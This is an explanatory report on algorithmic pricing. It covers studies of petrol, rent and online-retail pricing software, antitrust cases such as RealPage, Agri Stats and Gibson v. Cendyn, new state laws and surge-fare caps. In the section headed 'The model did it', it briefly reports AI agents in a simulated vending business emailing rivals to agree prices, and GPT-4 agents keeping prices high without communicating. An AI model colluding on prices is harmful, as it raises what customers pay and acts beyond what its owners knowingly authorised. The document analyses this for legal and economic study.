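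The timing is also puzzling. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software, which the team interprets as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut. But a year contains only about 105,000 five-minute rounds, while the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. Either commercial software learns faster, which is quite possible, or something else explains the delay.

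The records also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same supplier. If they did, the high margins might come from one program setting prices at both stations, and if not, from separate programs that learned not to undercut each other. The team says it knows of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm.

### Rents in American cities

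Calder-Wang and Kim collected the names of pricing software adopters from conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles, and matched them to yearly rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered about 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, and managers used pricing software for a third of the apartments. Almost all of these managers used either YieldStar from RealPage or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of the recommended rents.

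The researchers first worked out what each explanation predicts:

| | Better forecasting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Rents at least as high, emptier buildings |
| Users compared with non-users in a boom | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents at least as high, emptier buildings |
| Users' rents and occupancy as more neighbours adopt | Move in the same direction | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

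A boom can't separate the two, but a recession can. In 2009, in the depths of the financial crisis, buildings with the software charged about 4% less than similar buildings in the same city. By 2015 they charged nearly 3% more and were 0.7 percentage points emptier. The software was clearly helping landlords follow the market, down as well as up. (The lower rents in 2009 appear with all three statistical methods that Calder-Wang and Kim used, but the gain in occupancy is clear in only one.)

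Next they compared neighbourhoods within the same city and price range. When the share of apartments using YieldStar rose by ten percentage points, YieldStar buildings there charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy fell by 0.4 percentage points. For LRO the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 percentage points. Neither forecasting alone nor a wave of new tenants would move rents and occupancy in opposite directions. Rising running costs could, if they happened to affect the neighbourhoods where the software was spreading.

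To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments, then asked whether landlords acting alone or jointly would have set the observed rents. A lone seller's best markup depends on the price elasticity of demand, as in the first kettle example. If an apartment rents for $1,800 and its landlord acts alone, facing an elasticity of 3, the formula implies a cost of $1,200. If the landlord sets rents jointly with other users of the software, the group loses fewer tenants when it raises rents. If its elasticity is therefore 2.5, the same rent implies a cost of $1,080.

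Nobody outside the firm knows its true costs. But the number of similar buildings nearby affects the rent a landlord can charge, not the cost of running the building. If an assumption about how landlords behave is right, the costs it implies should therefore be unrelated to the competition around each building.

Before the 2017 merger, the assumption that users of the same program maximised their joint profit did better on this test than the assumption that each maximised its own, both for YieldStar and for LRO. There was no significant sign of coordination between users of the two programs, which suggests that sharing software matters, not just the spread of computers. For the period after the merger, the test could not tell full coordination from competition.

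The merger looks like a natural test because it put more than 95% of adopters with one supplier. In the following year, rents and occupancy didn't change measurably in the places it affected most. That could mean that shared software doesn't raise rents, or that RealPage had not yet combined the two systems. The company says it kept them and their databases apart.

The test picks the better of two descriptions of the market, so both could be wrong. "Coordination" here means only that rents look as if the users maximised their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and don't claim to know how this came about. The program might set rents to maximise joint profit, or it might underestimate how many tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent alone, as happened with the misread price tests in Hansen and colleagues' study. Baek and colleagues used Calder-Wang and Kim's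 demand estimates to simulate Boston landlords, who reached high rents through that kind of mistake. But their simulation treats real rents as the competitive level, so it can't show whether Boston's tenants are overpaying.

The software may also pool its users' private data, and better information by itself could change rents even if every landlord still acts alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a method for finding rents too high for any amount of shared information to explain.

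### What the coordination costs tenants

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of an apartment using the software in 2019, about 1.4% of the average rent. About 4.2 million American apartments used the two programs, so the total added rent was about $105 million a month, or $1.25 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its own monthly figure.) If all RealPage's customers had coordinated after the merger, the average increase would have been $53 a month.

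The Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's economists, made a much larger estimate in December 2024. According to NLIHC, a housing campaign group, the council put the cost at $70 a month for each apartment in a building that used the software, and more than $3.8 billion in 2023. The two estimates are not independent, because the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its elasticities (4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all buildings together) from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. The council moved the elasticity from the first figure towards the second in proportion to the share of apartments using the software.

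If that share is a quarter, the elasticity drops from 4.79 to about 4.08, and the formula for the best price gives a rent about 5% higher, or $73 more on an apartment that would otherwise cost $1,500. This calculation assumes that the users coordinate and estimates how much that would raise rents. The council also acknowledges that its elasticities stay the same however high rents go. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised their elasticities to roughly 3 and 1.3, so the council's method would now give a different answer.

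Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue, in an article on a PYMNTS site, that coordination in this market can't be worth much because apartment buildings are usually almost full. If one landlord raises the rent and ten tenants leave, a neighbour with two empty apartments can take only two of them. The neighbour gains little from the rent rise, so the two landlords would have gained little from planning it together. This would explain why the estimate of $25 is fairly small. By the same reasoning, coordination would be more profitable in a city with many empty apartments.

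None of these figures measures the software's total effect on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without software set their markups about 49% above the level that would have been most profitable for them in 2009–2011, and 29% below it in 2016–2019. Software corrected both mistakes. In Seattle, its net effect lowered rents in buildings that used it in 2009 and raised them in 2019, when coordination and the correction both pushed rents up. A ban on coordination would remove only part of the increase that tenants pay.

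The estimates cover only the period before the pandemic and before RealPage introduced its newer product, AI Revenue Management, in 2020. They may also be too low, because landlords without the software can raise their rents when their neighbours do, and the $25 figure leaves out those increases.

### Sellers on Amazon

Online repricers follow rules simple enough for an outsider to infer from prices alone. Chen and Wilson counted only a few sellers that had clearly automated their prices, but those sellers had offers on about half of the best-selling products. The count is a minimum because it would miss a seller whose program follows a less obvious rule.

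When two repricing programs undercut each other, a daily reset by one of them can keep prices high. Suppose the two kettle shops each cut their price to £1 below the other's, and the price falls by £1 an hour. One shop sets its program to jump back to £60 at three every morning. The other program, which always stays £1 below its rival, follows it up to £59. By the next night the price has dropped only to about £36, and then it jumps again. Customers pay about £48 on average, instead of close to £20 without the reset, and the second shop's owner may not know why prices stay high.

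Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) studied resets of this kind in online retail. Calder-Wang and Kim cite it, along with Brown and MacKay's work on online sellers of medicines, as evidence that repricers can lead to higher prices. They explain that the finding doesn't carry over to rents because RealPage says its software relies more on a building's own supply and demand than on competitors' rents, so a rival has no simple rule it can use to push rents up.

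Resets are easier to interpret than a rise in margins, because no forecast of demand would lead a seller to triple its price at three in the morning and spend the day lowering it. But a third seller that ignores the jump can make a reset fail, just as it can stop an AI agent from raising a repricer's prices. Resets may therefore raise the prices of some products and not others, and an average over thousands of products could hide this.

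### Less data, higher prices

Software raises prices partly because it can watch competitors closely, but a study of a petrol market suggests that taking away some of that information can also weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) examines a market where companies shared detailed, frequent price data until an antitrust case ended in a settlement. Afterwards, one company no longer had access to its rivals' data, competition softened and margins rose.

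This happens because, as in the example of the slow and fast kettle shops, a company that can't see its rivals' latest prices can't react to them. Its rivals know its price will stay the same, so they can price just below it instead of fighting a price war. Byrne and colleagues call this strategic ignorance. The study is about data, not pricing software, but it suggests that cutting off one seller's data feed could be a poor way to fix algorithmic pricing.

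### Firms that hire for AI pricing

The studies so far cover single industries. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, tried to measure AI pricing across the whole American economy using job advertisements. They searched about 339 million postings, nearly all those online in the United States from 2010 to early 2024, and found about 24,500 that asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing". These jobs' share of all pricing jobs rose more than tenfold, but peaked at only 1.5%, in 2021. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to advertise them.

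Firms that adopted AI pricing by this measure also had faster growth in markups, the ratio of price to cost. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), a Kansas City Fed publication that shares two authors with the paper, reports that when AI jobs make up one percentage point more of a firm's pricing jobs, its markup grows by an extra 0.3% in total over the period. For a product that costs $10 to make and sells for $15, that adds about 5 cents to the price.

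This is a correlation, and sales and employment also grew faster at the same firms, as they would at any firm that was doing well and could afford to hire specialists. Adams and colleagues also show that the link doesn't require collusion. In their model, a single firm with no competitors spends money on AI to learn what its customers will pay. Its markups rise because it gets closer to its best price, like the kettle seller who moves from £50 to £60. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) finds that prices respond more to changes in monetary policy in sectors where AI pricing is common. This fits the finding on rents that software follows the market in both directions.

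Job advertisements are a rough guide to who uses pricing software. A landlord who subscribes to RealPage, or a shop that rents a repricer for a monthly fee, doesn't need to hire people with AI skills, so the measure can miss the firms in the other studies. It can also overcount users. The biggest advertisers include the consultancy Deloitte, which may be hiring people to work on its clients' prices, and the bank JPMorgan Chase, where "pricing" may well mean valuing loans or securities.

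### How much of the economy this covers

The strongest evidence that software weakens competition comes from petrol in one country over three years and from large apartment buildings in American cities up to 2019. The two rent programs together cover about 10% of all rented homes in the United States. In both markets, customers won't go far for a better price, and the software uses unusually good information, from a public price register for petrol and from its own subscribers for rent. The findings may not apply to an online shop competing with a hundred others.

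The data also predate LLM pricing agents. The petrol and rent studies examined conventional software from specialist suppliers, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when shopkeepers let a chatbot set their prices.

Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could improve the evidence cheaply by carrying out a census of the software that petrol stations use. Researchers would no longer have to guess which stations have adopted pricing software. They could also see whether margins rise when neighbouring stations each use any pricing program, or only when they use the same one.

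## When does the law treat automated pricing as price-fixing?

Two studies found that German petrol margins and American rents rose where competing sellers used pricing software, but neither could show how the sellers came to charge more. How they did so matters in court because competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices, while charging a high price or matching a rival's is legal almost everywhere.

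### Why tacit collusion is usually lawful

According to Perkins Coie's *A 2026 Guide to Reassessing Algorithmic Antitrust Risk*, most American cases about pricing algorithms rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal "per se", meaning that the court doesn't ask whether prices rose or whether customers benefited. The people involved can go to prison. Courts judge most other agreements, including a shop's contract with its software supplier, by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

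EU law also covers "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never reach an agreement. British law has the same rule. Under both, a firm may still watch its rivals and adapt to what they do.

That leaves out tacit collusion. The kettle shop that stays at £60 because its rival would match any cut within a minute has made no deal. Donald Turner, an American law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that a court could do nothing useful about such a shop. A judge could hardly order it to ignore its rival, and ordering it to charge £20 would require the judge to know its costs and keep checking them, like a price regulator. Richard Posner, another legal scholar, replied that raising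 a price in the expectation that a rival will follow is much like making an offer, and following is like accepting it.

Courts have mostly sided with Turner and want evidence beyond parallel prices, such as meetings between the sellers or conduct that would make no sense unless the others did the same. For example, a kettle shop that raised its price from £20 to £60 alone would lose its customers to its rival, so if both shops do it on the same morning, a judge may reasonably suspect that they agreed to.

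### Posters on Amazon

The law is easiest to apply when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2013 and 2014 David Topkins, an executive at an online poster shop, agreed with competitors on the prices of certain posters on Amazon, then wrote code to make pricing software set those prices. Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

Two British sellers, Trod and GB eye, had a similar arrangement on Amazon's British site from 2011 to 2015. They agreed not to undercut each other unless a third seller was cheaper, and set their repricing software to follow the agreement. GB eye reported the cartel and escaped a fine, while Trod had to pay £163,371.

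In the kettle example, two repricers that always charge £1 less than the cheapest rival drive the price down to £20. If the owners agree not to undercut each other, each program matches the other's price but still undercuts any other seller. With no third seller, the price stays at £60, and neither owner has to check by hand whether the other is cheating.

These cases raise no new legal question, because the agreement would have been illegal even if the sellers had typed in every price themselves. They also leave the harder questions unanswered. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that American courts have never tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, because Topkins made a plea deal. The Justice Department also considered criminal charges over rent-setting software, but chose a civil case.

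### Landlords with the same software

Lawyers describe competitors that use the same vendor as a wheel. The vendor is the hub, its contract with each customer is a spoke, and an understanding among the customers is the rim. The arrangement is price-fixing if it has a rim; otherwise a court treats it as only a set of supply contracts and applies the rule of reason. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the antitrust division, said in a speech in May 2026 that these cases depend on whether there is a rim (Glad, in *Old Crime, New Code*).

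Competitors can form the rim of a hub-and-spoke arrangement without speaking to each other. The Eturas booking system capped travel agencies' discounts at 3%, and its operator announced the cap in a message to the agencies. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court may presume an agency that knew of the message took part in a concerted practice, unless the agency openly objected or told the authorities. Sending the message doesn't by itself prove that an agency knew about it.

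The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to share private data and to use software that they knew would align their pricing. The case did not depend on proving that the landlords had agreed on rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), both RealPage and the landlords had described the effect as a rising tide that raises all ships.

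One feature of the software pushed its recommended rents upward. The software derived a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and it never recommended a rent below the floor but did allow rents above the ceiling. For example, with a floor of $1,400 and a ceiling of $1,800, a calculated best rent of $1,300 in a weak month is raised to $1,400, while a best rent of $1,900 in a strong month stays at $1,900. The recommended rents average $1,650 instead of $1,600.

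RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina signed off on it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. It changes the software in several ways:

| What RealPage did, according to the complaint | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Set each rent with the help of competitors' private data | Uses only the landlord's own data and public data |
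| Trained its models on landlords' current private data | Trains only on data that is at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Let models pick up local effects | Uses no area smaller than a state in current models, or smaller than the country in new ones |
| Enforced the price floor but not the ceiling | Allows prices to pass both by the same percentage, which the landlord sets |
| Pushed landlords to accept its recommendations | Offers no reward for accepting them and lets each landlord configure automatic acceptance |
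| Hosted meetings where landlords discussed strategy | Allows no talk of pricing strategy, or of trends drawn from private data |

The rule on competitors' data has two exceptions. For a building with less than two years of history, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024. A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

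The settlement may not lower rents. It prevents the software from using competitors' private data, but the landlords that Baek and colleagues simulated reached high rents without such data. In the petrol market that Byrne and colleagues studied, margins rose after one company lost access to its rivals' data. The result could be different here because every RealPage customer loses the data at once. The new limits on the floor and ceiling should also remove a direct upward push on rents. Researchers could test whether the settlement lowers rents by repeating Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of rents and occupancy with data from after the settlement.

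Nine states are still suing RealPage despite its federal settlement. In September 2026 they asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the settlement had made their claims pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The judge refused to dismiss their case, the Illinois Attorney General announced on 2 October in *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have each settled with groups of states for $7 million. A third, Willow Bridge, agreed to a federal settlement without admitting anything, according to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026).

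Renters had also sued, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That equals about three and a half months of the added rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019, which was about $105 million a month. American law lets cartel victims claim three times their losses, so if that estimate is right, the tenants accepted a small fraction of what they might have won. But the estimate was uncertain, and their lawyers would first have had to prove the overcharge.

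### Chicken, pork and turkey

The government's case against Agri Stats matters for software vendors, although it involved no pricing algorithm. Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output straight from meat processors' accounts, checked them, and sold the results back to the processors. A typical sales report showed where a processor's price for a chicken product ranked, say fifth out of six, and how much more the processor would earn by charging the national average price. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to the shops and restaurants that bought the meat.

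Courts usually treat an exchange of information as evidence of a price-fixing agreement. In the Agri Stats case, the exchange itself was the alleged harm, a theory American enforcers have rarely used, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). A processor that knows its rivals will spot a price cut within a week has less reason to make one, with or without an agreement.

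The government's economist, Marc Rysman, had an unusually good test because Agri Stats stopped some reports. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) gives the results after allowing for other influences on prices:

| Event | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Pork reports stop | Down by up to 14.7% |
| Turkey reports stop | Down by up to 13.6% |
| Bacon reports start | Up by over 20% |
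| Bacon reports stop | Down by about 8.6% |

Rysman also found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product that the reports showed as cheap as to lower the price of one shown as expensive. In a competitive market, the two should be about equally likely. Rysman was one side's expert, and the case settled before a court could weigh these findings. The pork and turkey reports also stopped because of private lawsuits, and the lawsuits may have made processors more careful about prices in other ways. Still, prices that move in both directions when reports start and stop are stronger evidence than most studies of pricing software have.

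Under the settlement proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats must stop its sales reports, limit processors to data at least 45 days old on average, and offer most of its remaining reports to buyers on fair terms. A court order of 18 May required the company to follow these terms before any final judgment, and the public then had 60 days to comment (*United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc*, Federal Register, 2026). The judgment would last ten years, with a monitor for up to seven (St. James, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Sales Books And Rankings*). The payment to the states is only $350,000, according to the settlement order published by the Minnesota Attorney General.

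In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, the American Economic Liberties Project objects that Agri Stats' consultants can keep meeting competing processors, with only an unenforceable promise not to advise on price. It also warns that sensitive data could reappear on a public website. Opening the reports to buyers should help them bargain, but publication doesn't always solve the problem, because sellers' software can read public data too, as it does with Germany's petrol register.

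### Hotels that buy the same advice

*Gibson v. Cendyn* has gone furthest towards protecting shared pricing software. Hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used pricing recommendations from Cendyn, a software company. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, they claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to license the software and follow its prices, and that the separate licences, taken together, had raised room rates. A trial court dismissed both claims, and on appeal the guests dropped the first.

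In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected the second claim as well, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). The guests argued that a court should examine the arrangement if competitors chose the same supplier and prices then rose. The judges required "a causal link between the contested agreement and an anticompetitive restraint of trade", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). On this view, two kettle shops do not restrict competition just by hiring the same pricing consultant, even if both then charge more.

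The Justice Department had argued in support of the guests. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* says that the ruling exempts a whole class of agreements from the rule of reason, although experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices. In RealPage, the government said that the landlords' contracts themselves made them pool private data. A licence that only delivers advice is much easier to defend, so the exemption looks smaller by comparison.

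Trial courts have split in a similar way. In December 2024, a Seattle court allowed a price-fixing claim to proceed against Yardi, another maker of rent software. Another court dismissed a case against casino hotels, mainly because the plaintiffs had not described any agreement among the hotels.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspects that Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a tool that lets hotels compare their performance with that of competitors. It opened a case on 24 February 2026 and announced it in March. CoStar, which owns STR, is also under investigation. *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) lists February to August 2026 as the period for gathering information, and the CMA had not decided whether there was enough evidence of an infringement. The case resembles Agri Stats more than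 Cendyn, because the suspicion concerns the data the hotels received, not a recommended price.

The European Commission's cases involving pricing software have so far been mainly against manufacturers. In 2018 it fined Asus, Philips, Pioneer and Denon & Marantz a total of about €111 million for stopping online shops from discounting their products. The manufacturers used monitoring software to find shops that cut prices, then pressed them to raise prices again. Because other shops' repricing software followed the cheapest seller, getting one shop to raise its price could raise prices across many shops. A Commission official said in 2025 that several investigations into algorithmic pricing were under way, but did not name the companies.

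### Do Uber's drivers fix prices?

Uber has long described its drivers as independent businesses. Independent taxi drivers who agreed on a fare would be fixing prices, yet Uber's drivers all charge the fare that one program calculates. In the earlier example with a multiplier of 1.59, a driver willing to work for 1.3 times the normal fare can't offer a rider that price.

Spencer Meyer, a passenger from Connecticut, sued Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, on this basis in December 2015. Meyer argued that each driver accepted Uber's terms knowing that the others had too, and that this common knowledge was the rim of the conspiracy. In *Meyer v. Kalanick*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in March 2016 that the claim was plausible enough to proceed, and wrote that new technology for price-fixing "need not leave antitrust law behind".

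No court decided whether Meyer was right. Uber joined the case and insisted on private arbitration, which its terms of service required, and an appeals court ruled in 2017 that Meyer had agreed to those terms. The arbitrator found for Uber in 2020. Meyer tried to have the decision thrown out because the arbitrator had said that ruling against Uber would make it unsafe for him to walk the streets at night. Rakoff decided that the remark was a joke and let the decision stand.

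Uber's best defence is that the common fare is part of the service. A rider who had to compare offers from 20 drivers would wait longer, and Castillo's Houston estimates suggest that a centrally calculated surge benefits riders overall. A court would consider that argument only under the rule of reason, not if it found price-fixing per se. If drivers were employees, the price-fixing problem would disappear, because a single firm may set its own prices. Upfront pricing has also weakened Meyer's theory, because drivers no longer receive a fixed share of the fare and so have less to gain from a joint plan to raise it.

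### New laws on shared software

California and New York have changed their laws to make shared algorithms easier to challenge. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The definition is not limited to private data. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. Using one is not illegal in itself.

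The law's less noticed part, which lowers what plaintiffs must allege at the start of a case, may matter more. A complaint under California's competition law now only has to describe facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs can therefore get further before they have seen the defendant's software and emails, where the evidence usually is. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million.

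New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes but goes much further. It applies to software that collects rents, supply or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or occupancy levels. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents with such software breaks the law, and so does anyone who uses it to help landlords avoid competing. The law covers old data and data used only for training. The federal RealPage settlement allows training on data more than a year old, so software that satisfies the settlement could still be illegal in New York.

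RealPage sued to block the New York law in November 2025, arguing that the American constitution protects its recommendations as speech. The practical objection is that the law also covers software that pools data to forecast demand without affecting competition. Rent software responds to falling markets as well as rising ones, so without it landlords will probably adjust rents more slowly, which helps tenants in a boom and hurts them in a recession. The law also hurts small landlords more than large ones, which can train software on data from their own thousands of flats.

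### Programs that only watch public prices

A seller whose own program reads competitors' published prices and reacts to them usually isn't liable for price-fixing. Shopkeepers have always matched their rivals' prices, and the program just does it faster. In Brown and MacKay's model, this can raise prices to the monopoly level, but the rival hasn't agreed to anything and has only learned that its price cuts will be matched.

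But companies can use public prices to send each other messages. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight American airlines and the company that ran their shared fare database. The airlines had announced fare rises weeks ahead, watched whether the others followed, and then confirmed, changed or withdrew them. Some attached codes to fares to show competitors which route had prompted a retaliatory price cut. Few travellers saw any of this. The airlines settled without a trial and agreed to stop most such announcements.

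That case suggests that when pricing software sets a price customers can pay today, it is ordinary competition, even if a rival's program reads the price a minute later. A price increase that appears at three in the morning, when nobody is shopping, and is reversed if no rival follows is closer to the airlines' announcements. Daily resets like those that keep some online prices high fall between the two, because the first shop really does sell at its new price but may be raising it to get the other shop to follow. Without an email or instruction that explains the reset, a court would probably treat it as one firm's decision.

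### "The model did it"

AI agents can also make agreements themselves. In Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, models emailed their rivals and settled on prices. If companies had owned the machines, there would have been a written agreement that the owners might have known nothing about.

Glad addressed this in the May 2026 speech, but said the speech was not a preview of how the department would charge anyone. Glad told the audience of competition lawyers that "The model did it" is not compliance. In Glad's account, intent depends on what people knew when they decided to contribute to a system and rely on it. A company that knowingly uses an agent to do what it could not lawfully do itself is responsible, regardless of who or what wrote the messages. A lawyer's approval is no defence, because prosecutors must prove that the conduct was intentional but not that the person knew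 it was a crime.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors reach a similar result by treating a pricing algorithm, like an employee, as under the firm's control. This should make it easier to hold a European company responsible for its agent's emails, since employers there are often liable for staff who join a cartel without permission. In an American criminal case, an owner who did not know what the agent was doing would have a better defence, but not one who had read the agent's log and left it running.

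Glad also said a language model could become the hub. If two competitors give one model confidential data on prices and capacity, and each understands that its data will shape the advice the other receives, the analysis is the same as for a shared rent program. Glad noted that most AI providers by default train on what users type. But business contracts often exclude this, and a model trained on a firm's prices months ago would be a poor guide to its current prices. A vendor that builds a pricing service on a model and feeds it every customer's current data is a more likely hub.

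Fixing prices through software also leaves more evidence than doing it at a meeting in a hotel. Changes to settings are time-stamped, questions to a model are logged, and engineers and account managers may know what a program does. These employees have had a financial reason to report price-fixing since January 2026, when the department paid its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million.

None of this applies to programs that keep prices high without communicating, like the GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues or the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues. No rim agreement links their owners, who share no data and make no promises to each other. If intent is judged by human decisions, the only intent is that each owner wanted to make money. Osborne Clarke's *Competition, antitrust and trade* lists such systems among the concerns about algorithms in Britain, but that doesn't supply a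 legal theory against them.

Authorities have a few tools that don't require proof of an agreement between companies. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition", but in 1984 an appeal court stopped it from using that power against petrol-additive makers whose parallel pricing showed no sign of collusion. Since 2023 Germany's competition authority has been able to order changes in a market where competition is seriously and persistently disturbed. It can do so even if no company has broken the law, which would make this power a better fit than a cartel case for pricing programs that don't communicate with each other.

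### Should regulators test the software?

Another option, proposed by the economist Joseph Harrington, is to ban algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding rivals' restraint and punishing their price cuts, whether or not the sellers agreed to fix prices. Programs are far easier to test than people, because officials can copy a program, run it in a simulated market, force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds, as Calvano and colleagues did.

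The research makes such a test look less reliable than it first seemed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that a program can react to a price cut without having learned to punish it. The high prices also depended on which two programs were paired, so a program that looks dangerous when tested against its own copy might be harmless against its real rivals in the market, or the reverse. With language models, changing a few lines of instructions can change the result, and a firm may rewrite those lines the day after the test.

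Even a good test would produce many false alarms if harmful programs are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 pricing programs keep prices high, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 harmful programs and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged programs would be harmless.

Jason Hartline and other computer scientists proposed a different kind of audit in 2024, based on a seller's past prices instead of its code. It tests whether the seller could have earned much more by consistently charging a different price, given what its rivals charged. The two kettle shops at £60 fail, because either would have made £1,599 a week instead of £800 by charging £59. Two shops that have competed down to £21 pass, because each makes £39.50 a week and would make nothing at £20 or £22.

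The audit requires the shop's costs but not its code, and the result doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. It relies on those costs being accurate, so a shop that claimed to pay £59 for a kettle would pass at £60. It would also fail a lone seller who has charged £50 for years out of habit, since £60 would have earned more. The £1,599 assumes that the rival would not have reacted. A shop whose rival matches its prices within a minute could never have earned that much, so the audit penalises it for tacit collusion, which the law currently permits. Legislators would have to reopen the argument between Turner and Posner before anyone could enforce the audit.

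Opponents of stricter rules say the rules would ban software that mostly does good. The CMA itself says such tools can intensify competition, lower costs and help prices follow demand. A simple ban on programs that read competitors' prices could well make matters worse. It would stop shops from undercutting each other quickly, and it would make every seller "oblivious" in Wu and Zeevi's sense. The prices of oblivious sellers can rise to the monopoly level because the sellers misread their own price tests.

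Requiring firms to keep records would be less burdensome than any of these rules and would not ban any software. Under Justice Department guidance updated in November 2024, prosecutors already consider whether a company has assessed the competition risks of its pricing software and whether compliance staff were involved when it introduced the software. If firms also had to keep each version of a program, its instructions and the data it used, an authority that noticed suspicious prices could rerun the actual programs against each other to learn whether they had caused the high prices. It would still have to find an agreement before it could punish anyone.

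## How have governments limited surge fares?

Competition law has done little to limit surge fares, partly because no court has decided whether Uber's drivers are competitors who fix a price together. Governments that object to surges have therefore mostly limited the fare directly. Some limit it only in emergencies and others all year round, and Delhi once stopped surges altogether.

### What a cap does to the taxi example

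With 1,200 requests, 600 drivers and the elasticities used earlier, the market clears at 1.59 times the normal fare and 756 people travel. If a city caps the multiplier at 1.5, requests fall only to 1,200/1.5, or 800, while the number of drivers rises to 600 × √1.5, or about 735. About 735 people get a ride and 65 don't.

The cap reduces the number of rides by only 21, but it changes who travels by more than that. Of the 800 people who want a ride at a multiplier of 1.5, 44 would have stayed at home at 1.59. If the app assigns cars at random, about 40 of those 44 get one, and about 60 people who would have paid the higher fare do not. The other riders, nearly 700 of them, each save 87 cents on a trip that costs $10 before the surge.

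When the fare no longer decides who travels, distance, patience and drivers' preferences do, so real apps don't hand out cars at random. A driver with more requests than they can serve will tend to skip short trips, long pickups and awkward destinations. The people left waiting are therefore often those far from the nearest car or unable to keep trying for half an hour. If the shortage sets off a wild goose chase, the cap prevents far more than 21 rides.

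The result also depends on how drivers respond to the fare:

| Highest multiplier allowed | Rides, if drivers respond (h = 0.5) | Left waiting | Rides, if drivers don't respond (h = 0) | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no surge) | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1.5 | 735 | 65 | 600 | 200 |
| 2 | 756 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

A cap does the least damage when drivers don't respond to fares at all. In that case, the cap of 1.5 leaves 200 people waiting, but the same 600 cars still carry 600 people, who pay 1.5 times the normal fare instead of double. The drivers and the company lose exactly what the riders save.

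A cap of 2 has no effect in this shortage. In a worse one, with 2,400 requests, the market would clear at 2.52, and the cap would leave about 350 people without a car.

### Limits for emergencies

New York's law against price gouging dates from the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were rising. It bans "unconscionably excessive prices" during an "abnormal disruption of the market" (VentureBeat, *Under legal pressure, Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies*). This can be a storm, a power failure, a strike, a war, civil disorder or anything else that leads to a declared emergency (Washington Examiner, *Uber settles with New York AG, will comply with price gouging law*).

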